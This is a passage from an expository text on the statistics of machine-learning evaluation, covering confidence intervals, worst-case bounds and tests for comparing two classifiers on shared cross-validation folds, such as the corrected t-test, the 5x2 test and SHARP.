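Independent validation avoids the dependence by changing the order of training and testing. *How to Use Independent Validation in Python* (von Oertzen, Diemerling and von Oertzen, 2026) describes the procedure and provides software for it. The analyst trains a classifier on a few people, uses it to label one new person, and records whether the label is correct. The analyst then adds that person to the training set, retrains the classifier, and repeats the process with the next person until nobody is left.

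A person's label can influence only later predictions, unlike in cross-validation. If the labels are independent coin flips, each prediction has a 50% chance of being correct whatever happened before it, so the number of correct predictions follows the binomial distribution exactly.

When there is a real signal, accuracy rises as the training set grows, so the raw score underestimates the final classifier's accuracy. On the invented learning curve 0.85 − 2/n, where n is the training size, a team with 40 people that starts by training on five would average 72.6% over the 35 predictions, although its final classifier has an accuracy of 80%. von Oertzen and colleagues correct for this by fitting a curve of the same form, a − b/n, separately for each class. They start from flat prior assumptions about a and b and calculate which values are plausible given the sequence of correct and wrong predictions.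 The result is a credible interval, a range that contains the accuracy with a stated probability if the model and the prior assumptions are right. The software can calculate this interval for any training size, including an infinite one.

Their example has 178 wines of three types. They trained a support vector machine on five wines, then added one wine at a time. Its estimated balanced accuracy was 65.5%, with a 95% credible interval from 58.1% to 72.1%, compared with a chance level of 33.3%. The analysis took 173 rounds of training, far fewer than the method of Bates and colleagues needs. However, the interval is for the accuracy expected with unlimited training data, and a team that will deploy a classifier trained on 178 examples should ask for the accuracy at that size.

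The evidence for these intervals is limited. Von Oertzen and colleagues do not test how often the intervals contain the true accuracy, and they rely on earlier work by Kim and von Oertzen for the binomial distribution. They acknowledge that the curve fits poorly for very small training sets. They also acknowledge that predictions are not fully independent at that stage, because a misclassified example can affect the next predictions once it joins the training set. The result also depends on the order in which people enter. Averaging over many orders would make it more stable but would make the predictions dependent again, since each person would be tested before some people and after others.

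Fixed class sizes cause another problem. If a study has exactly ten patients and ten healthy people, and the first few in the sequence are mostly patients, the next person is more likely to be healthy. In such a study, a majority-vote classifier that starts with no training data would score 38% on average instead of 50%. This is a weaker form of the class-proportion bias in leave-one-out. Adding one person from each class at a time would keep the training set balanced.

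### Worst-case bounds

Learning theory offers one-sided guarantees of the form "the true error is at most the observed error plus a penalty". The simplest penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives it as a special case of a more general bound. For n independent predictions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$E \le \hat{E} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

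The table compares this penalty at 95% confidence with the margin from the normal approximation for an accuracy of 70%.

| Independent predictions | Hoeffding penalty | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 12 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.4 points |

The Hoeffding penalty is about 1.6 times as large, because it has to hold for any distribution of errors. It is even more conservative for very accurate classifiers, because it does not shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Penalties based on the observed variance do shrink, but they include an extra term that matters in small samples. With 100 predictions and an accuracy of 70%, the version Gorriz gives has a penalty of 13 percentage points, slightly more than Hoeffding's.

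A bound that assumes independent predictions can fail more often than its stated rate when applied to cross-validation. In the 90-example simulation of Bates and colleagues, the Hoeffding penalty would be 12.9 points. The true standard deviation was about 8.5 points, so the bound would fail roughly 6% of the time instead of at most 5%. Gorriz warns against treating results from K-fold cross-validation as independent and proposes bounds that allow for dependence. One of them holds however strongly the folds depend on each other, because it doesn't assume that averaging over folds reduces the error. With ten folds of ten people, the Hoeffding penalty is the same as for a test set of ten, or 39 points, so an observed accuracy of 70% would give a lower bound of only 31%. Two folds of 50 would reduce the penalty to 17 points, but each classifier would train on only half the data.

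Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, use a bound that also depends on how complex the classifier is. They add the penalty to the cross-validated error and declare an effect only if the total is below 50%. For a linear classifier, one version is

$$E \le \hat{E} + \min_{\lambda > 1/2} \frac{1}{2\lambda - 1}\left[\hat{E} + \frac{2\lambda^2}{n}\left(D + \ln\frac{1}{\eta}\right)\right]$$

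where D grows with the size of the classifier's weights and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − η. Take 100 people, a cross-validated error of 30%, D = 1 and η = 0.05. The best λ is about 2.5, the penalty is just under 20 points, and the upper limit for the error is just under 50%. An accuracy of 70% would therefore only narrowly count as better than chance, and 69% would not, although both would be well above the threshold of a permutation test in most studies of that size. Gorriz and colleagues suggest relaxing η to 0.5. The upper limit then falls to about 42%, but the formal guarantee is no better than even odds.

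In their null simulations, with one to six features and 20 to 500 examples, the bound's false positive rate was always below the nominal level, but the permutation test's rate sometimes exceeded it. Part of that excess may come from their p-value formula, which omits the 1 usually added to the numerator. With 100 shuffles, this omission raises the false positive rate from 5% to 5.9%.

These bounds take little computing time, and a result that passes one is strong evidence. In small studies, however, the guaranteed range is often too wide to show how accurate a classifier is. In the 2026 paper, Gorriz also finds that a bound based on the training error can be tighter than one based on cross-validation when a small sample contains several subgroups, because some training folds may contain hardly any members of the rarer ones. This result concerns classifiers with few features, which cannot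 overfit much.

### Typical errors by sample size

A reader of a published paper usually has only the accuracy and the sample size. Varoquaux gives typical error ranges for this situation, based on simulations. He trained a linear support vector machine on two normally distributed classes, separated just enough to give an accuracy of 75%. He then compared the cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new examples. The table gives the range of the middle 90% of the differences, in percentage points.

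| Examples | 50 random splits, 20% for testing | Leave-one-out | Independent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −19 to +15 | −20 to +18 | −15 to +12 |
| 100 | −10 to +8 | −10 to +10 | −7 to +7 |
| 200 | −7 to +5 | −7 to +7 | −5 to +5 |
| 300 | −5 to +4 | −6 to +6 | −4 to +4 |
| 1,000 | −3 to +2 | −3 to +3 | −2 to +2 |

With 100 examples, the leave-one-out range is about 1.4 times as wide as the binomial one, so the variance is about twice as large. Varoquaux summarises the results as ±15 points for 30 examples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. The ±15 is too small for his own simulations, where the errors reached 18 to 20 points. The median sample size in the 642 brain-imaging studies he collected was 89, so an error of about 10 points is typical for the field.

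These ranges are a useful check on a paper that reports no interval or bases its interval on the spread between folds. They are only a rough guide because they come from one classifier and one accuracy. Varoquaux warns that the errors can be much larger if the examples are related or the classifier is unstable.

The ranges also apply only to an analysis that the team fixed in advance. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every second session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. They reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. An interval around the best result would not account for its being picked from almost 50.

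### Whether more splits solve the problem

Varoquaux also co-wrote the 2026 study by Eve and colleagues, who conclude that cross-validation reduces the variance of benchmark results "surprisingly well". In their simulations, 200 random splits were as good as a test set 5 to 15 times larger, and with real medical images and text, 20 splits were as good as one up to about 11 times larger. These results are compatible with the wide error ranges because Varoquaux compares the cross-validated accuracy with the true accuracy, while Eve and colleagues compare many splits with a single one.

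Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 75% and there are 100 examples. A single split with 20 test examples gives a 90% range of about ±16 points around that accuracy. In Varoquaux's simulation, averaging 50 such splits gave a range from −10 to +8 points. Averaging therefore reduces the error roughly as much as tripling the test set would, but the remaining error is still large.

A gain of about five is unsurprising when each split tests 20% of the data, because repeated splits eventually test everyone. Larger gains occur when classifiers from different splits make different mistakes on the same people, so that averaging removes some of the noise from each fit. Eve and colleagues estimate the gain from K splits as approximately

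$$G_K \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega}$$

where ω is the fraction of the data in each test set multiplied by the correlation between two classifiers' errors on the people they both tested. If the classifiers make identical mistakes, ω = 0.2, and 20 splits give a gain of 4.2. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain is 6.9. Three splits are enough for a first estimate of ω, so an analyst can stop early if more splits would help little. The formula leaves out the dependence that arises because a person tested in one split helps train the classifier in another, and that dependence grows as samples get smaller. Eve and colleagues accordingly found smaller gains when there were very few labelled examples.

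The gain also does not directly give a confidence interval. Eve and colleagues subtract each trained model's true error before they calculate the variance, so their measure excludes the variation in accuracy between training sets, which an interval for $A_n$ has to include. A team with a small dataset can use repeated splits to get a steadier estimate, but it still needs a method such as that of Bates and colleagues to calculate the interval.

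## Comparing two classifiers on the same folds

Researchers often want to know whether one classifier is more accurate than another, or whether brain scans predict a disease better than blood tests. They usually evaluate both classifiers on the same folds and subtract one accuracy from the other within each fold. This pairing helps because a fold with many difficult cases tends to lower both accuracies without changing their difference much.

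The most common way to test the average difference is the paired t-test. With J fold differences that have mean $\bar{D}$ and standard deviation S,

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{S\sqrt{1/J}}$$

Suppose one classifier beats another by an average of 3 percentage points over ten folds, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error is 4/√10, or 1.26 points, so t = 2.37. With nine degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 0.04, and a team would report a significant improvement.

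### Why the ordinary test fails, and why repetition makes it worse

The paired t-test assumes that the ten differences are independent. Subtracting one classifier's accuracy from the other's removes effects that are equal for both, but effects that favour one classifier remain. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives an example with a nearest-neighbour classifier and two folds. The data contain a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of the other. If the whole small cluster lands in one fold, the classifier does badly on both folds. It has no similar training points when it is tested on the cluster, and when it trains on the cluster, some of those points become misleading neighbours for test points of the other class. If the cluster splits evenly, the classifier does well on both folds. A classifier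 that does not rely on neighbours might not be affected, in which case the difference between the two classifiers would be large on both folds or small on both.

Dietterich also measured this dependence in ten-fold cross-validation on a letter-recognition task. The differences between the two classifiers were significantly correlated across folds of the same dataset, but not across independent datasets.

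Let σ² be the variance of one fold's difference and ρ the correlation between any two of them. As with the accuracies of a single classifier, the spread between folds underestimates the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The variance of the average difference is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D}) = \mathbb{E}[S^2]\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The ordinary test includes only the 1/J term. The term it leaves out does not shrink as J grows, so repeating the cross-validation makes the test worse. If the team repeats its ten-fold cross-validation 30 times and the mean and standard deviation stay the same, J rises to 300 and t rises to 13. Even an average difference of half a point would then give t = 2.17 and count as significant.

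As with the binomial test, the mistake is to count each repetition as new data. Eve and colleagues found that more splits make the estimate more stable. But two equally accurate classifiers will almost always differ slightly on a particular sample of 100 people, and with enough repetitions that chance difference will be statistically significant in the t-test.

Switching to a test that does not assume normality doesn't help. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, also assumes that the differences are independent, as does a permutation test that randomly flips the sign of each fold's difference.

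### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich traced the excessive t-values mainly to the numerator, the average difference across folds. In experiments with synthetic data, overlapping training sets made the variance estimate only slightly too low, but the average difference was occasionally far from the truth because the differences on all the folds were off in the same direction. When he replaced the average with the difference from a single fold, the statistic behaved much better.

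The resulting test uses five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation. In repetition r, the analyst divides the data at random into two halves, trains both classifiers on each half and tests them on the other. This gives two differences, $D_{Ar}$ and $D_{Br}$, whose variance is $S_r^2 = (D_{Ar} - D_{Br})^2/2$. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{D_{A1}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5} S_r^2}}$$

The analyst compares the t statistic with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, so a result is significant at the 5% level if t is above 2.57 or below −2.57.

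Suppose the five pairs of differences, in percentage points, are (4, 1), (3, 2), (6, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2). The five variances average 4, so the denominator is the square root of 4, or 2. The first difference is 4, which gives t = 2.0 and p = 0.10. But the order of the ten differences is arbitrary. If the 6 had come first, t would have been 3.0 (p = 0.03), and if a 1 had come first, t would have been 0.5 (p = 0.64).

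Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, observed that the result can depend on factors that should not matter, and proposed a version that uses all ten differences:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5}\left(D_{Ar}^2 + D_{Br}^2\right)}{2\sum_{r=1}^{5} S_r^2}$$

Under the null hypothesis, F approximately follows an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. In the example, F is 2.5 whatever the order, below the 4.74 needed for significance at the 5% level. In Alpaydin's simulations, this version had fewer false positives and more power than the original.

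Neither version is exact. Dietterich's derivation assumes that the two differences in a repetition are independent, that the five variances are independent of each other, and that the numerator is independent of the denominator. The first assumption is false because each half trains the classifiers that are tested on the other half, and the second is false because all five repetitions use the same people. Using two folds does at least keep the training sets within a repetition from overlapping. Dietterich chose five repetitions by experiment, because the variance estimate was noisy with fewer and the dependence between repetitions seemed to cause problems with more.

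To check the false positive rate with real algorithms, Dietterich weakened either a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier until the two were equally accurate on each of three tasks. The ten-fold t-test had up to twice the intended rate of false positives, while the 5×2 test's rate was acceptable. The ten-fold test was also the most powerful, so Dietterich allows its use where missing a real difference would be worse than a false positive. The 5×2 test often misses real differences. On the letter-recognition task, it detected a gap of ten percentage points only about a third of the time.

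For algorithms too slow to train ten times, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test on a single split into training and test data. It considers only the test cases on which exactly one classifier is wrong. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of cases that only classifier A or only classifier B gets wrong, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_A - n_B| - 1)^2}{n_A + n_B}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If A alone is wrong on 5 cases and B alone on 15, the statistic is 4.05, just above the threshold. The test is close to a binomial test of whether 15 heads in 20 flips is surprising for a fair coin. It therefore suits a separate test set, but on pooled cross-validated predictions it has the same weakness as the binomial test against chance. It also ignores how much the result would change with a different training set.

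### Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, keep the average over all the folds and enlarge its standard error. They replace 1/J with $1/J + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$:

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{S\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

The extra term follows from the variance formula if the correlation ρ equals the fraction of the data in each test set. With ten folds, this fraction is 0.1, so ρ/(1 − ρ) = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, the ratio of test to training examples.

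In the opening example, the factor under the square root rises from 0.1 to 0.211, which raises the standard error from 1.26 to 1.84 points. As a result, t falls from 2.37 to 1.63 and p rises from about 0.04 to about 0.14, so the 3-point improvement is no longer significant.

The correction also limits the effect of repetition. With 300 fold differences and the same mean and standard deviation, t would be 2.22, and more repetitions could never raise it above 2.25. The p-value would still fall to about 0.03. Some of this drop is legitimate, because averaging over many divisions of the data removes the noise from any single division.

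Nobody measures ρ in this test, and its true value depends on the algorithms and the data. For ten normally distributed differences with equal correlations, the formulas give the following false positive rates at the 5% level.

| True correlation between folds | Ordinary t-test | Corrected t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 19% |

The corrected test is therefore much safer than the ordinary one, but it is exact only if the correlation is 0.1. Nadeau and Bengio developed it for repeated random splits, and other researchers later applied it to K-fold cross-validation. *Corrected test statistics for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples* documents correctR, software that compares two models at a time using random splits, K-fold cross-validation or repeated K-fold cross-validation.

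### How often published comparisons ignore the dependence

Zeng and colleagues searched for biomedical papers from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation to compare models. They included only journals with an impact factor of at least 15, reasoning that these have the strictest statistical review. Of 2,400 papers, 1,875 compared model performance, but only 867 clearly reported a test or a confidence interval for the comparison. In most of those, the procedure was unclear or did not use results from cross-validation folds. After further exclusions, 210 papers described a test on fold results clearly enough to judge.

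Of these 210 papers, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds, most often the paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test. Of the other six, four used the corrected t-test, one the 5×2 test and one a test based on the spread of the fold differences. The share of papers with an invalid test did not change detectably over the five years. It also had no detectable relation to the journal's impact factor, the strictness of its policies or whether the researchers shared their data and code. Neuroscience had the lowest share, at 84%, but the differences between fields were not statistically significant.

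A language model screened the papers first. In a check of 50 papers, it agreed with two human readers on only 39 about whether the paper tested the comparison. Nearly all its errors were papers it wrongly included, so people read all 1,197 papers it passed and checked the classification of every test. The 97% figure is therefore probably accurate for the 210 papers. It does not cover the larger group with no clear test, some of which compared only the averages.

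Zeng and colleagues attribute the problem to a gap in researchers' training rather than carelessness, and list three of their own earlier papers that made the same mistake. Readers who don't know that fold results are correlated won't spot the error even when the code is shared.

### Simulating two equally good classifiers

Measuring false positives requires two classifiers that differ on the data at hand but have the same expected accuracy. Zeng and colleagues construct them as follows:

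1. Draw a sample, such as 1,000 examples, from a much larger dataset.
2. Make two copies of the sample.
3. In each copy, shuffle the labels of the same percentage of examples, choosing the shuffles independently.
4. Run the same learning algorithm on both copies with identical folds. Train on the partly shuffled labels, but test on the original ones.
5. Apply the statistical test to the fold differences and record whether it is significant.
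6. Repeat with new samples that share no examples with earlier ones, up to 100 times.

The two classifiers learn from different errors, so they make different predictions. Neither has an advantage on average, so every significant result is a false positive. The large datasets contained handwritten digits, brain measurements, forest types and metabolic networks. Two of the four tasks involved predicting a number instead of a class. Zeng and colleagues varied the sample size from 100 to 2,000, the shuffled share from 10% to 100%, and the tuning method, which gave 420 scenarios.

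The table shows the average false positive rates of tests that ignore the dependence between folds.

| Test and data | One ten-fold run | 30 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test on folds, all 420 scenarios | 19% | 77% |
| Paired t-test on folds, metabolic networks | 24% | 81% |
| Paired t-test on individual predictions, metabolic networks | 38% | 84% |
| Paired t-test on folds, forest types | 13% | 72% |
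| DeLong's test on individual predictions, forest types | 21% | 77% |

The Wilcoxon test performed about as badly as the paired t-test. DeLong's test compares the AUCs of two classifiers and assumes that predictions for different examples are independent. Using individual predictions instead of fold averages gave worse results, probably because predictions from the same trained classifier are more strongly correlated than averages from different folds.

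An average false positive rate of 19% for a single run would correspond to a correlation of about 0.13 in the simple normal model, slightly more than the corrected t-test assumes. This fits the corrected test's mixed results. Its false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of the scenarios with five folds and in 44% of those with ten. But the test controlled its false positive rate under a second simulation scheme, so its validity depends on the classifiers and the data.

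A test failed a scenario only if the whole 95% interval for its false positive rate lay above 5%. With 100 samples, this takes at least ten false positives, so a test with a true rate of 7% would usually pass. Where the corrected test failed, its true rate was therefore unlikely to be only slightly above 5%.

### How folds and repetitions change which differences look significant

Even researchers who use a corrected test can get different answers from the same data by changing the cross-validation. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, using brain scans to classify children by sex and to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people and people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people.

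In their simulated comparison, they trained a logistic regression in each fold, then added a random vector to its coefficients to make one classifier and subtracted the same vector to make the other. Neither classifier was better by design. They then applied a paired t-test at the 5% level and counted how often the result was significant over 100 runs.

In the children's data, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of significant results by an average of 49 percentage points, while going from two folds to 50 raised it by 7 points. These shares are not pure false positive rates, because each run uses the same random vector in every fold, so one of its two classifiers may be slightly better for new people. But repeating the cross-validation does not change the true difference, so the 49-point rise shows how much the test's result depends on the arbitrary number of repetitions.

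The corrected t-test gave higher p-values, but they still depended on the number of folds and repetitions. Fifty folds tended to give lower p-values than two in all three datasets. One reason is that a single two-fold run has only one degree of freedom, so t must exceed 12.7 for significance, compared with about 2.0 for 50 folds. In the Alzheimer's data, many repetitions also gave the lowest p-values, as the worked example suggests.

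Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared five ordinary classifiers, using four tests and varying the number of folds (five values from 2 to 50) and repetitions (five values from 1 to 10). This gave 100 analyses for each pair of classifiers. In the children's data, every pair differed significantly in at least one analysis, but no pair did in all 100, even though the average accuracies ranged from 59% to 72%. In the Alzheimer's data, all five classifiers' accuracies were between 78% and 80%, yet some analyses produced significant differences.

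A researcher who tries several of these analyses and reports the one that favours a new method can therefore often find a significant result. Readers would struggle to notice, because papers use almost any number of folds between two and ten without explaining the choice. Choosing the folds, repetitions and test before seeing the results guards against this selective reporting.

Jafrasteh and colleagues recommend McNemar's or DeLong's test for comparisons on a single dataset because the results of both depended less on the number of folds. But a test can give consistent results across different numbers of folds and still be invalid because it produces too many false positives. Zeng and colleagues found that DeLong's test did produce too many, with a false positive rate of 21% after one ten-fold run. They did not include McNemar's test in their comparison.

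The two studies probably disagree partly because their simulations differ. Jafrasteh and colleagues derived both classifiers from the same trained model, so much of the variation from training cancels out. Zeng and colleagues trained each classifier on its own noisy labels, so one can end up better than the other by chance, and DeLong's test doesn't allow for this. Real comparisons usually involve two separately trained classifiers, so the second design is more relevant here.

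### A test built on two separate halves

Zeng and colleagues propose a test that estimates the correlation instead of assuming a value. They call it SHARP, short for split-half repeated. For 100 people and five folds, it works as follows:

1. Divide the people at random into two halves of 50, A and B.
2. Run five-fold cross-validation of both classifiers within half A, using the same folds for both, and average the five differences to get $D_{A1}$.
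3. Do the same within half B to get $D_{B1}$. The two results are independent because the halves have no people in common.
4. Repeat with new random halves, 60 times in all, to get 60 pairs of results.
5. Average all 120 results to get $\bar{D}$.
6. Estimate the variance σ² of a single result and the correlation ρ between results from different repetitions, and use them to calculate the standard error of $\bar{D}$.

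The independent pairs make step 6 possible. Results from the two halves of the same split are independent, so half their average squared difference estimates σ². Results from different splits share people, which makes them more alike, so half their average squared difference estimates σ²(1 − ρ). Comparing the two gives an estimate of ρ. A single run of ordinary cross-validation has no such independent pair, which is the reason for Bengio and Grandvalet's impossibility theorem.

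With J repetitions, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Suppose the average difference is 2 points, σ is 2 points and ρ is 0.4. With 60 repetitions, the standard error is 1.27 points, so z = 1.58 and p is about 0.11. Treating the 120 results as independent would give a standard error of 0.18 points and z = 11. More repetitions would barely change the SHARP result, since ρσ² accounts for almost all the variance of the average difference.

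Zeng and colleagues estimated σ² and ρ by maximum likelihood, assuming normally distributed results and no true difference between the classifiers. They tried several estimation methods and chose this one because it controlled false positives best.

### How well the split-half test performs

In nearly all of the 420 scenarios, SHARP's false positive rate was not significantly above 5%, and this also held under the second simulation scheme. The 5×2 tests also controlled false positives, but had less power.

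To measure power, Zeng and colleagues shuffled labels in only one of the two copies, which made the classifier trained on the clean copy better on average. They counted a detection only if the test favoured that classifier. SHARP with five folds detected the difference more often than any other valid test. SHARP's average power was 27.8 percentage points higher than that of the 5×2 t-test, which uses only one of its ten differences in the numerator. The corrected t-test had the second-highest power, close to SHARP's, and with five folds it was about as powerful as SHARP under the second scheme.

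SHARP's 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two classifiers contained the true value 96% of the time on average. Tests that ignore the dependence gave intervals that were much too narrow, while the 5×2 t-test gave intervals so wide that they almost always contained it. The corrected t-test with five folds averaged 95% coverage, but this varied widely between scenarios under the first scheme.

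SHARP's main drawback is its smaller training sets. With 100 people and five folds, it trains each classifier on 40 people, compared with 80 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. This matters if the two classifiers would rank differently when trained on all 100.

In a hypothetical study of 40 people, one classifier's accuracy follows the learning curve 0.85 − 2/n. A simpler classifier, with accuracy 0.80 − 0.5/n, learns faster but levels off earlier.

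| Training set | Flexible classifier | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 people (SHARP, five folds) | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 32 people (ordinary five-fold) | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| 40 people (final classifier) | 80.0% | 78.8% |

SHARP would tend to favour the simple classifier by 4.4 points, even though the flexible one would be better when trained on all 40 people. The 5×2 test has a similar problem because it trains the classifiers on 20 people.

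The coverage figure does not include this error. Zeng and colleagues took the true difference to be the average of the cross-validated differences over all their samples. For SHARP, that average appears to reflect the difference at the reduced training size, not the full one. If wrong labels do more damage in small training sets, SHARP would have had a larger difference to detect, so the power comparison may also favour it somewhat.

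All this evidence comes from the team that designed the test. The simulations cover four datasets, and each comparison uses the same algorithm twice with different label noise. Comparisons between different algorithms, such as a neural network and a logistic regression, may produce different correlations. SHARP should adapt to these better than a test with a fixed correlation, because it estimates the correlation from the data. Independent trials on such comparisons would be stronger evidence than this reasoning.

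### Choosing a test and reporting it

Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP as the default for a single dataset and the corrected t-test as a reasonable alternative when the sample is small. For most of the studies discussed here, the corrected test is more practical. SHARP would split a study of 40 people into halves of 20, and five folds would then test each classifier on only four people at a time. Zeng and colleagues had to leave out samples of 100 handwritten digits because SHARP could not guarantee that every test set would include all ten digits.

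The corrected test needs no training beyond ordinary cross-validation. Five folds seem preferable to ten, given the test's results in the simulations, and a p-value just below 0.05 deserves little confidence. With several hundred examples or more, an analyst can run SHARP and check whether the classifiers' ranking changes with training set size.

If there is enough data for a large separate test set, McNemar's test on that set is a simpler and valid way to compare the two trained classifiers. It doesn't show which algorithm would do better with another training set.

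A test on one dataset supports a conclusion only about the population the data came from. With two to five datasets, Zeng and colleagues suggest testing each one separately and checking whether the results agree. With more than five, an analyst can apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the average difference between the two classifiers on each dataset. This test is valid because results from separate datasets are independent, although its power is low with fewer than ten datasets.

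Zeng and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of folds and repetitions, the exact test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and how many values they entered into it. Even a corrected test can be invalid if researchers enter the wrong number of values. After 30 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst should enter all 300 fold differences. Some researchers instead average the ten differences in each repetition and enter the 30 averages, which vary only because they divided the same people into folds differently each time. If those averages had a standard deviation of 0.8 points in the opening example, the corrected formula would give t = 9.9 instead of 2.2.
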